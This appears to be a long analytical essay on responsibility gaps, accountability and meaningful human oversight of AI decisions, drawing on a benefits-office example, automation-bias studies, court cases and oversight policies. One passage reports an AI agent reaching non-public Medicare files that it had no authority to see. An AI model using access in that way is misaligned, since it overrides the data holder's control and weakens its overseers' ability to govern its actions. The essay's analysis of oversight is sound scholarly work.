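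In the benefits office, the officer, the head and the vendor all helped cause the refusal, and all had some duty to guard against it, so the claimant could ask each of them for an explanation. Kiener suggests that people with more responsibility may have a stronger duty to answer, and that it may be appropriate to approach them first. He acknowledges that measuring how much responsibility someone has depends on one's theory of causation.

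The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement. The lorry driver did nothing that he would have reason to change, so on Shoemaker's account he has nothing to answer for. Baum and colleagues repeat Kiener's reply that the driver had an earlier chance to respond to the reasons against hitting pedestrians, when he checked his brakes and watched his speed. But perhaps the callous driver only lacks the sorrow that a decent person would feel, which would explain what is wrong with him without making him answerable. Kiener says that his argument is not conclusive, and offers answerability as the best explanation of such cases.

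If Kiener is right, he has refuted part of Matthias's first step. Matthias counts people as responsible if they should be able to explain their actions or are fitting targets of attitudes such as resentment and praise, and he requires control for both. Kiener's argument removes the control requirement for owing an explanation, but it does not show that anyone deserves resentment for a harm they could not control. Three people could owe the claimant an explanation while nobody deserves blame. "Abundance" and "gap" would then both be accurate, because they describe different kinds of responsibility.

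Oimann and Tollon (2024), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, think that participants in this debate often talk past each other because they leave their assumptions about responsibility unstated. They trace the disagreement to an old philosophical question about whether being responsible is prior to being held responsible. Some philosophers think we should hold people responsible because they already are. Others think that to be responsible is to be someone whom our practices properly hold responsible. Evidence about how people assign responsibility matters more on the second view, though its supporters can still say that a practice is unfair.

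### What people attribute and feel

Lima and colleagues provide evidence of this kind in two surveys about bail, one on advisers and one on decision-makers. Each respondent read eight short cases, four with an AI in that role and four with a human. The cases varied in whether the adviser or decision-maker favoured bail and whether the defendant reoffended within two years. Respondents then rated statements such as "The AI program should justify their advice" on a scale from −3 to 3.

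The table gives the estimated difference between the ratings for humans and for AI. A positive number means respondents attributed more of that kind of responsibility to humans.

| Notion of responsibility | Advisers | Decision-makers |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Power (having the skills) | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Task | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Obligation | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Duty to justify | 0.17 | −0.02 (not significant) |
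| Cause | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.09 (not significant) |
| Blame | 0.11 (not significant) | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Praise | 0.13 (not significant) | 0.46 |
| Liability | 0.12 (not significant) | −0.05 (not significant) |

Blame and liability received the lowest ratings of all, for humans and AI alike, so the similar figures for blame do not mean that respondents blamed the AI heavily. Blame depended much more on what the adviser or decision-maker recommended than on whether it was human. Favouring release rather than jail raised blame by 0.88 points for advisers and 1.13 for decision-makers. The surveys did not detect a significant difference in blame between humans and AI, but this does not prove that people blame them equally.

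Respondents also had little information for judging whether anyone deserved blame. They saw a defendant's details, a recommendation or decision, and the result. To apply the control and knowledge conditions, they would also have needed to know how long the judge had to decide, what else the judge could have found out, and whether the AI's developers knew of a fault. And most philosophers who write about moral agency would say that an AI program is not a fitting target of blame, whatever rating respondents give it.

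Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked people about their own responsibility. In an online experiment, 274 participants oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten short videos. In each video the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. An AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe. This left participants with six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group.

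In the last video, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated statements including "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from 1 to 7. Those with one option felt significantly less responsible than each of the other groups. They also felt they had less causal influence on the crash and less knowledge of it. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between people with two, four and six options.

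Accuracy in the first nine videos followed a similar pattern. People with one option did better because the AI always left the right action available, but cutting the options from six to four or two did not detectably improve accuracy. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without making overseers feel less responsible, as long as a meaningful choice remains. They also warn against pseudo-choices, which offer a choice but no real way to prevent harm.

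The last video seems to show that a pseudo-choice can make people feel more responsible. No participant could have prevented the crash, yet those with at least two options felt more responsible for it than those with one. They did not know that the crash was unavoidable, and after nine videos in which the right choice had saved the drone, they could reasonably suspect that they had chosen badly. Their ratings therefore reflect how much control they believed they had, and such beliefs can be wrong.

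The findings on the AI and its developer are less clear. Faas and colleagues state in their abstract that judgements about both did not differ between the groups, but their results include a significant difference in how people with one option and people with six rated the AI. The participants were also not trained drone operators, and their decisions had no real consequences.

Studies like these can help an organisation predict whom the public will confront after a failure, or whether a new screen will make staff feel that the decisions are no longer theirs, but they cannot establish who deserves blame. An officer might feel guilty about all 88 errors, including the 70 she had little chance of noticing, or feel nothing about the 3 she knew were wrong. Giving her a second button could make her feel more responsible without helping her find any errors. If her managers and the public also saw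 her as more responsible, she could become what researchers call a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent.

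## Accountability and liability: who must answer and pay

The claimant who was wrongly refused the benefit can appeal. A tribunal will then expect the department to justify the refusal, whether or not anyone there is to blame. If the claimant did qualify, the department has to pay, even if the officer read the file as carefully as possible in the 90 seconds available.

### What makes someone accountable

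According to Bovens, holding someone to account usually has three stages. The actor reports on its conduct, the forum questions the actor, and the forum may then pass a judgement that has consequences.

In the appeal, the department gives the tribunal the claimant's file and its reasons for the decision. The tribunal asks why the officer ignored a payslip showing lower earnings, and then upholds or replaces the decision. But if the office kept no record of how the AI read the payslip, the department can tell the tribunal what it decided but can hardly explain why.

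Bovens uses the word "consequences" instead of "sanctions" partly because many ombudsmen cannot formally punish anyone, yet are very effective at getting redress for people. Consequences can include rewards, a veto over the actor's decision, or having to explain a failure in front of television cameras. The body that imposes them may be different from the one that reviewed the actor's conduct, as when an auditor exposes waste and parliament puts pressure on the minister.

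His definition excludes some practices that officials call accountability. Publishing the AI's error rate would be transparency, because no particular forum would have to examine the figure. Consulting claimants' groups before buying the AI would be participation, because the head would not have to justify anything to them. Accountability mostly comes after the conduct, although *An Interactionist View of Accountability* allows that a forum may also monitor an actor while it acts.

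An AI system does not fit easily into the actor's role. The office's AI might give the tribunal a fluent explanation, but it has no post or money to lose. An order to retrain or withdraw it has to go to the department or the vendor. A forum therefore needs a person or an organisation to question, and that party has to explain how it chose, tested or supervised the AI.

Bovens's definition of accountability does not require the actor to have controlled the outcome. Under the Carltona principle, a minister may have to answer to parliament for a refusal that an official signed in a case the minister had never heard of. Being accountable for the refusal is therefore not evidence that the minister could have changed it.

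### Paying without being at fault

Someone who sues for negligence usually has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability removes that requirement. In the English case *Rylands v Fletcher*, a mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir, and its water broke through old shafts into a neighbour's mine. The House of Lords held the mill owner liable in 1868, although he had not been careless himself.

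Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrongdoing, most often an employer for an employee's. In a case that reached the House of Lords in 1942, the driver of a petrol tanker lit a cigarette while delivering petrol to a garage and threw away the match, which started a fire. His employer was liable, even though it had nobody there to stop him, because he was doing his job at the time, however badly.

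In a 2012 case about abuse at a school, Lord Phillips of the UK Supreme Court gave five usual reasons for making employers pay for their employees' wrongs. The employer is more likely to have money or insurance. The employee was acting on the employer's behalf, probably as part of its business, and the employer created the risk by giving the employee that work. The employee was also under the employer's control to some degree. He added that control now mainly means that an employer can direct what an employee does, not necessarily how. An employer can have that control and still be unable to prevent a particular act.

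Another reason economists give is that liability without fault changes what organisations do. Suppose the department had to pay £50 for every wrong decision. The 96 that the officer signs each week would cost it £4,800. Correcting the AI's rule on irregular earnings would reduce them to about 61 and save about £1,750 a week. If the department had to pay only when it was negligent, and could show that its review was reasonable, it would pay nothing with or without the correction.

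If such a rule made the department pay only for errors that began with the AI, the department could avoid all payments by going back to officers working alone, even if they made more mistakes. Charging the department for every wrong decision, whatever its source, would not create that incentive.

Existing law offers the claimant less than this example might suggest. English courts have been unwilling to let people sue over careless benefit decisions when they can appeal instead. Vicarious liability normally requires a wrong by a person, so an AI that misreads a payslip does not trigger it as a careless employee would. The EU's 2024 product liability directive expressly treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, property damage and loss of data, but not purely financial loss such as an unpaid benefit.

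### When responsibility exceeds ability

Engineers working on highly automated cars have proposed a design rule for dividing tasks between people and machines, under which a party's responsibility should not exceed its authority, and its authority should not exceed its ability. They define responsibility as a duty that someone assigns in advance and may later enforce by holding the party to account. Authority is what the party is allowed to do. Ability includes skill and resources such as time and tools.

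The benefits office breaks this rule. In the 100 files a week where the AI is wrong, the officer answers for every decision and has the authority to change every one, but she finds the error in time in only 15. The office could increase her ability to find errors by giving her more time and access to more documents. It could also reduce her responsibility by making the department head answer for errors that nobody could reasonably find in 90 seconds. Taking away her authority to overrule the AI would also keep her authority from exceeding her ability, but the office would lose the 12 corrections she makes.

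If the office changes nothing and a scandal follows, the officer may become a moral crumple zone. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined this term by analogy with the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room indicated only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The light misled the operators into thinking the valve was shut, yet early explanations of the accident concentrated on their mistakes.

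Outside observers can make this worse. Douer and Meyer (2020), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, compared how users and observers in laboratory pairs judge the user's responsibility. They warn that observers may overrate what the user contributed and blame someone who was right to trust the system. The managers at the cheese factory may have made this mistake when they held an operator fully responsible for obeying an alert that was almost always correct.

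Making the department pay is easier to defend than disciplining the officer, even when neither could have caught the error in that file. Strict liability seems to break the engineers' rule as well, since a company may have to pay for harm it could not have prevented. But the company chose the activity, can insure against the losses and can spread the cost over its customers. It can also decide how much time and information its staff have. The officer can do none of this, and somebody else sets her 90 seconds.

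### The test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated system was driving. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator, sat behind the wheel and was supposed to take over if necessary.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. It was not designed to account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. After the system recognised the emergency, it waited a second before acting, a delay Uber had included to avoid hard braking in response to false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car manufacturer's own emergency braking while its system was driving, and had reduced the crew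 from two operators to one.

The Board found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor, along with Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

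In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The company had already settled with members of Herzberg's family. In 2020, another county charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez only partly fits Elish's term "moral crumple zone". She was the only person to face criminal charges, although the Board had found serious failings at Uber. But the term describes people with little control, and Vasquez could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. Uber could not have braked for her that night, but it could have kept the second operator, checked whether operators were paying attention and designed the software to expect people in the road.

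### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. McGee settled with the plaintiffs before trial, and the case against Tesla went ahead.

The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had not given adequate warnings. Tesla blamed McGee, who had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

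Tesla has to pay about $243 million, roughly 74% of all the damages, although the jury assigned it only a third of the responsibility. The difference comes from punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The amount Tesla has to pay is therefore a poor measure of how much it contributed to the crash.

The percentages don't measure causal influence either. A jury's shares of compensation must add up to 100%, but Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility need not. If the crash would have been prevented by McGee looking up, and also by Autopilot being unavailable on that road, then McGee and Autopilot each have a degree of responsibility of 1. The percentages also don't measure control. McGee could have braked at the junction if he had been looking, whereas Tesla could only have changed the system beforehand, for every driver.

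Tesla said it would appeal. At the end of August 2025, it asked the trial judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

### The Medicare portal

In 2026, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI gained access to non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI answered for this at a parliamentary hearing.

Being able to reach the files did not give the agent legal authority to do so. The public body responsible for the files was entitled to decide who could see them. The agent's actions helped cause what happened, as did the choices of whoever gave it a task and the means to reach the portal.

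OpenAI could decide in advance what tools its agents had and what limits applied to them. But it had effective control over this particular act only if somebody at the company, or a safeguard they had set up, could have detected what the agent was doing and stopped it in time. Whether anyone deserves blame depends partly on whether they should have expected an agent to behave this way, and on what precautions they took.

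Accountability is easier to locate. OpenAI appeared at the hearing, where members of a parliament could question it. Their judgement could have consequences even without a fine, since Bovens counts reputational damage as a consequence. OpenAI had to explain how it had built and supervised the agent, which it could do whether or not anyone there had known about the access as it happened.

The table records who held each attribute in the three cases. The entries for moral responsibility are judgements that a reader might dispute.

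| | Tempe | Benavides v. Tesla | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Vasquez, to take over the car; Uber, to run the test | McGee, as the driver | The public body responsible for the files |
| Causal influence | Vasquez, Uber and its system | McGee, Tesla and its system | The agent, and the people who built it and set it to work |
| Effective control | Vasquez, over this crash if she had been watching; Uber, over the risk on all its tests | McGee, over the car if he had been watching; Tesla, over Autopilot's design | OpenAI, over the agent's tools and limits; over this act only if someone or something could have stopped it in time |
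| Moral responsibility | Vasquez, for looking away; Uber's managers, for risks they could have reduced | McGee, for looking away; people at Tesla, if they knew of the danger and could have reduced it | People at OpenAI, if they should have foreseen the access and prevented it |
| Accountability | Vasquez, to a criminal court; Uber, to the safety investigators | Tesla, to a civil jury; McGee faced the plaintiffs' claims but settled | OpenAI, to a parliamentary hearing |

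### How accountability can create control

So far, accountability has come after the event and fallen on people regardless of what they were able to do. But people who expect to answer for a decision may prepare by reading more carefully or asking for more documents. Bovens says accountability is also about prevention and anticipation. If he is right, making the officer answerable could give her some of the control she lacks.

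Psychologists tested this idea with flight simulators while studying automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of one's own checks. This bias causes errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, and errors of commission, where a person follows the aid's wrong advice.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured how often people made these errors when nobody had tried to make them accountable. In one experiment, 80 students tracked a target, watched gauges and reported their position on a map. Half had an automated aid that told them when to respond. The experimenters warned them that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always right. The aid failed to flag six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students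 followed an average of 3.92 of them, and only one student followed none.

The students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. An aid can reduce total errors while leaving people worse at catching those that remain. The benefits office also faces this difficulty.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published a test of accountability in 2000 that used a similar simulated flight. Some students expected to have to justify their performance afterwards, and the experimenters varied which part. Those accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of omission and commission. Accountability for other parts of the job, such as speed, did not bring the same improvement. These results therefore would not support a benefits office that holds its officers accountable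 for how many files they finish.

An earlier study of professional pilots, *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues), found that imposing accountability had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported that pattern among students as well as pilots. But people who are careful by nature may both feel more accountable and check more often, so the pattern does not prove that feeling accountable caused the checking.

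Newer tests are few and small. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* tested 52 students on identifying targets in a simulated combat task, with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable.

In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) asked whether accountability works without an experimenter in the room. Forty people played a computer game alongside an automated agent. Half of the participants expected to be interviewed afterwards, while the rest believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how many resources they shared and in their own and the agent's scores, but not in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. Wilkins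 calls the results "not conclusive". The expected interview may not explain them, because the groups also differed in whether they believed anyone was recording their play.

The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives indirect support. It counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four that did not, experts did tasks that matched their real work. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer, and the survey suggests these workers had little incentive to check the AI's advice. But the experts also knew more about their tasks, so incentives may be only part of the explanation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and the interface.

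Accountability can also do harm. Hall (2015) lists studies that linked it to wasted resources, flawed performance evaluations and more stereotyping by age. People may work out what their audience wants to hear, and *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla) gives this as a reason to expect limits to accountability's benefits. For example, an officer who thinks her manager wants her to agree with the AI may find it easier to justify a wrong refusal the AI recommended than a wrong payment she chose herself. Wilkins cites a 1999 review that found accountability usually helped most when people learned of it before deciding and did not know their audience.

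A well-designed duty to answer could lead the officer to reject the three wrong recommendations a week that she now signs knowingly. To correct many more, she would have to notice errors that she now misses. Accountability might help her notice some of these, but it would not give her more time. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, found that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention. This affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not fix it.

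The department head could do more, because the head controls the time, the documents and the policy. If an auditor asked every month how many wrong recommendations the officers had approved, the head would have to start checking a sample of approved files, which might reveal the fault in the rule on irregular earnings. An appeals tribunal is less likely to prompt these checks, because it sees only the claimants who suspect a mistake and appeal.

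## Why a human signature does not show human control

Suppose the auditor asks the department head how the office prevents wrong decisions. The head has a ready answer, which is that an officer opens and signs every file, so a person is in control. Written out in full, this is an argument with five steps:

1. A human signed the decision.
2. So she had the authority to make it.
3. So she could have rejected the AI's recommendation.
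4. So she would have rejected it if it had been wrong.
5. So the outcome reflects her judgement.

In the benefits office, the first three steps hold for all 1,000 files: the officer signs each decision, the rules entitle her to make it, and her decision stands whenever she overrules the AI. But the fourth step holds for only 12 of the AI's 100 weekly errors. The other 88 go out with her valid signature, even though she was free to overrule the AI.

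Her signature is therefore weak evidence that a decision is right. Before she opens a file, there is a 90% chance that the AI's recommendation is correct. Of the 980 recommendations she approves, 892 (91%) are correct, so her approval should raise confidence in a recommendation by only about one percentage point. If she caught every error, every recommendation she approved would be correct.

### Where the steps fail

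A signature usually shows that the signer had the authority to make the decision, but officials sometimes make decisions that the law reserves for someone else, as a junior minister did in Gerry Adams's case.

A signer may have the authority to overrule an AI system without being free to use that authority. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), warns that people may follow a system because they fear the consequences of wrongly overruling it. An officer who wrongly overrules the AI has nobody else to blame, whereas she could have blamed the AI for a wrong recommendation she approved. This may be why the officer in the running case signs three decisions a week that she knows are wrong.

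The briefing also describes how the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but from the start the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

Most of the errors in the benefits office get through because the officer's ability to reject a recommendation does not ensure that she would reject a wrong one. The inference from "could have rejected it" to "would have rejected it" seems stronger than it is because "could" is ambiguous. Anyone standing at a locked safe could turn the dial to the right numbers, in the sense that nothing prevents the movement, but someone who does not know the combination cannot open the safe. Similarly, the officer can reject any recommendation, but to reject the wrong ones she has to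 know which they are.

The officer has only 90 seconds a file, and she also lacks information that more time may not give her. *The Ineliminable Anchor* includes a short proof about automated monitors that also applies to her. If two cases leave identical records but call for different verdicts, a monitor that reads only the record must give both the same verdict, and so gets one wrong. Adding a second monitor that reads the same record does not help. Suppose the officer's screen shows only "earnings above the limit" for two claimants, and the AI has misread one claimant's payslip. However long she studies the screen, she can't tell which claimant it was without seeing the payslips.

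The last step can fail even if the officer catches every error, because she judges only the files and options that reach her. Suppose another program closed some claims as incomplete before anyone saw them. An auditor could learn nothing about those claims from her record on her 1,000 files, even if it was perfect. Or her screen might let her pay or refuse a claim but not ask the claimant for a missing document. Whoever designed that screen has agenda control, meaning they shape which options reach the decision-maker without signing anything.

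A signature can also leave it unclear how much of a judgement is the signer's own. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, points out a problem with this reasoning. The score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use it if it may only support sentences that judges would have chosen anyway. The department head faces the same problem if he claims both that the AI improves the officer's decisions and that she would have made exactly the same decisions without it.

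### Green's review of oversight policies

Governments have relied on versions of the five-step argument for years. Green reviewed 41 policy documents from around the world that call for a person to oversee public-sector algorithms. Twenty, all laws or proposed laws, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Fourteen emphasise that a person must keep discretion, and ten of those concern US risk-assessment tools in criminal justice and child welfare. The other seven require human input to be "meaningful".

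A restriction on solely automated decisions secures little more than the first step, because an agency can get around it by adding someone who approves everything. A requirement for discretion secures the third step. The seven documents that ask for meaningful input come closest to the fourth. Green found that none of them defines "meaningful" precisely, but that together they suggest the reviewer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, must understand how it works, and must consider all relevant information instead of depending on its output.

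Green concluded that most of the evidence then available gave little reason to expect people to provide the protection these policies promise. Police in London using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges regularly departed from risk tools' advice, but often to detain people the tools recommended releasing, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explaining an algorithm's output sometimes made people trust it more even when it was wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, however, staff overrode many of a child welfare tool's errors.

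Some of the guidance Green reviewed warns that decisions should count as solely automated if people agree with an algorithm too often. An office might respond by aiming for more disagreement, which is easy to produce and may do harm. Suppose the head told the officer to overrule the AI 100 times a week instead of 20, and she chose the extra 80 files at random from those she now approves. She would correct about 7 more errors but overturn about 73 more correct recommendations, raising the number of wrong decisions from 96 a week to about 162.

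Green's second criticism is that these policies can make matters worse by reassuring people about algorithms that an agency should not be using. They also shift blame towards the staff who operate the algorithm. After the Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief said that the technology had not failed, although Green reports that he had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time.

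Much of the evidence in Green's 2022 review concerns risk scores and simple predictions. Language models can also give fluent reasons for their recommendations, so newer experiments are a better guide to how an officer might respond to them.

### When reviewers receive wrong advice

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two general reasons why people follow incorrect advice from automated systems, a form of automation bias. They may overlook signs of an error, or they may believe that the system's judgement is better than their own. More documents might help an officer who overlooks signs of an error, but they would be less help to one who sees the payslip and assumes that the AI has information she lacks.

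*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Forty-four doctors each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

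Half the doctors received the AI's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Three assessors scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The accuracy of the doctors' first-choice diagnoses was 90.5% with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

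The trial had no group working without AI, so its result has two possible explanations. The flawed advice may have led doctors away from diagnoses they would have reached alone, or they may have only lacked the help the other group received. Only the first is clearly automation bias. Either way, the doctors' freedom to ignore the AI and their training to question it did not protect their diagnoses from its errors.

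An earlier mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found much larger effects. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), 27 radiologists rated 40 cases with suggestions they believed came from an AI, and 12 of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did much better with wrong suggestions, but still rated only 45.5% of those cases correctly, compared with 82.3% when the suggestion was right.

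In another experiment in the same paper, humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made people less accurate whichever label it carried. Some of what looks like deference to machines may therefore be the ordinary effect of hearing someone else's answer first. If so, the officer might do better to form a view before she sees a recommendation from either an AI or a colleague.

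In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 jobs, with no AI or with simulated AI recommendations that had different levels of racial bias. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants chose equally qualified white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the AI was biased, their choices mirrored its bias. Since they had chosen evenly without AI, the bias in their decisions came from the recommendations.

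Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment in which 1,411 people working in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. The participants were as likely to follow a generic AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair. The fair AI reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it (EU Policy Lab, 2025). So whoever chose the AI had some control over how fair the decisions were, while the people making the decisions did little to filter out discriminatory advice.

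In other settings, people defer much less. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites a study in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and several others in which people often overrode AI. In one laboratory study, advice changed people's predictions in only 7% of cases. The review also cites evidence that some judges do better than the algorithm. But frequent overrides do not mean that people are exercising good judgment. In another study it covers, a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race predicted when judges departed from the advice.

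The most encouraging evidence comes from a task much like the officer's. Courts in Los Angeles receive up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, most of which the defendant never contests. Staff attorneys have about four minutes to check each case, with a file averaging about 55 pages, against more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that should have led to an amended filing before judgment.

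These errors occurred without the AI assistant that Worledge and colleagues later built, so a signature can be weak evidence of control even when no AI is involved. The assistant checks each legal requirement and links its recommendation to the relevant quotation or table in the case file. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those who used it were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster than those who did not. The gains were largest for requirements that involved a lot of searching through documents.

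The students had more time than court staff do, and their improvement in overall accuracy does not mean they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. But the design addresses a weakness that Green identified in explanations, which is that they give a reviewer more to believe without helping her check it. A link to the payslip lets her check the assistant's answer herself.

### Triggering an output and shaping it

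*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets out a common way to classify human oversight by the person's position. A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors the system and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. The officer is in the loop, but that position does not show how much her input can change.

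Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, classify arrangements by what the person's input can change. They borrow an idea from the theory of computation called an oracle machine, a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source and continue with the answer. In their version, the outside source is a human. A question is a "real query" only if different answers lead to different sets of possible outputs. The ability to stop the program altogether does not count towards this. There are three main classes:

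- In trivial monitoring, the program asks the human no real queries. It computes the same result whoever is watching, and the human can only let it continue or stop it. An example is a route planner that offers a driver one route to accept or reject.
- In an endpoint action, the program asks one real query, and the human's answer is the final output. The planner offers several routes and the driver picks one.
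- In an involved interaction, the program asks more than one real query, possibly with no limit fixed in advance. The driver and the planner work out the destination, the timing and the stops together.

In trivial monitoring, a person can trigger or block an output but cannot change it. If the officer could only approve a refusal or leave it unsigned, a claimant the AI had wrongly refused would get no money either way. But she can turn the refusal into a payment, so her review is an endpoint action.

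But these classes describe which answers a person can give, and don't show which she will give. An officer who repeats every recommendation still counts as performing an endpoint action, even though the office would make the same decisions without her. The classification can therefore help an auditor check the third step of the argument, but it cannot establish the fourth. Chiodo and colleagues are aware of this limit and do not assume that the human's answers are correct. They combine the three classes with a list of ways the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person or outside pressures can cause a failure.

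They class the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame in Paris, for example, as a failed endpoint action. The detection system reported a fire but not its exact location. The employee on duty, who was on his third day in the job, sent a guard to check, and the guard climbed to the attic of the wrong building. More than 30 minutes passed between the first alert and the call to the fire brigade. The system had correctly detected a fire, and people could act on its alert, but they did not have enough information to act well.

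The theory also treats some tasks as mathematically equivalent even though they are very different for a person. For example, instead of asking 20 fixed yes-or-no questions, a program could list every combination of answers and ask the person to choose one. The list would have 1,048,576 options, too many for a person to choose from in practice.

Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction, partly because each question shows something about how the system reaches its result. In the benefits office, the AI could ask the officer whether a claimant's earnings were regular before it applied the earnings rule. That could prevent many of the 40 weekly errors caused by treating irregular earnings as regular, although answering would take some of her 90 seconds. It would also make it harder to work out afterwards whether her answer or the AI's calculation caused a mistake. Chiodo and colleagues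 think this trade-off between explaining a decision and assigning responsibility for it is unavoidable.

### How courts and regulators look behind the signature

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions, which come with safeguards, include decisions that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly consented to. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording the article to clarify when such decisions are allowed.

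As Green reports, European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidance that human oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. They rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would let an organisation avoid the restriction by having someone sign.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber said members of a specialist team had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic. The company had not made clear how much the team had influenced the decisions or what qualifications its members had, and it had not spoken to the drivers personally beforehand.

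Under this approach, an organisation that claims a person was in control must prove it. The benefits department would therefore have reason to keep records of what its officers read and how they reached their decisions. But such records cannot show whether an officer finds errors, because a well-qualified officer could open every document, write a sensible note and still approve most of the wrong recommendations.

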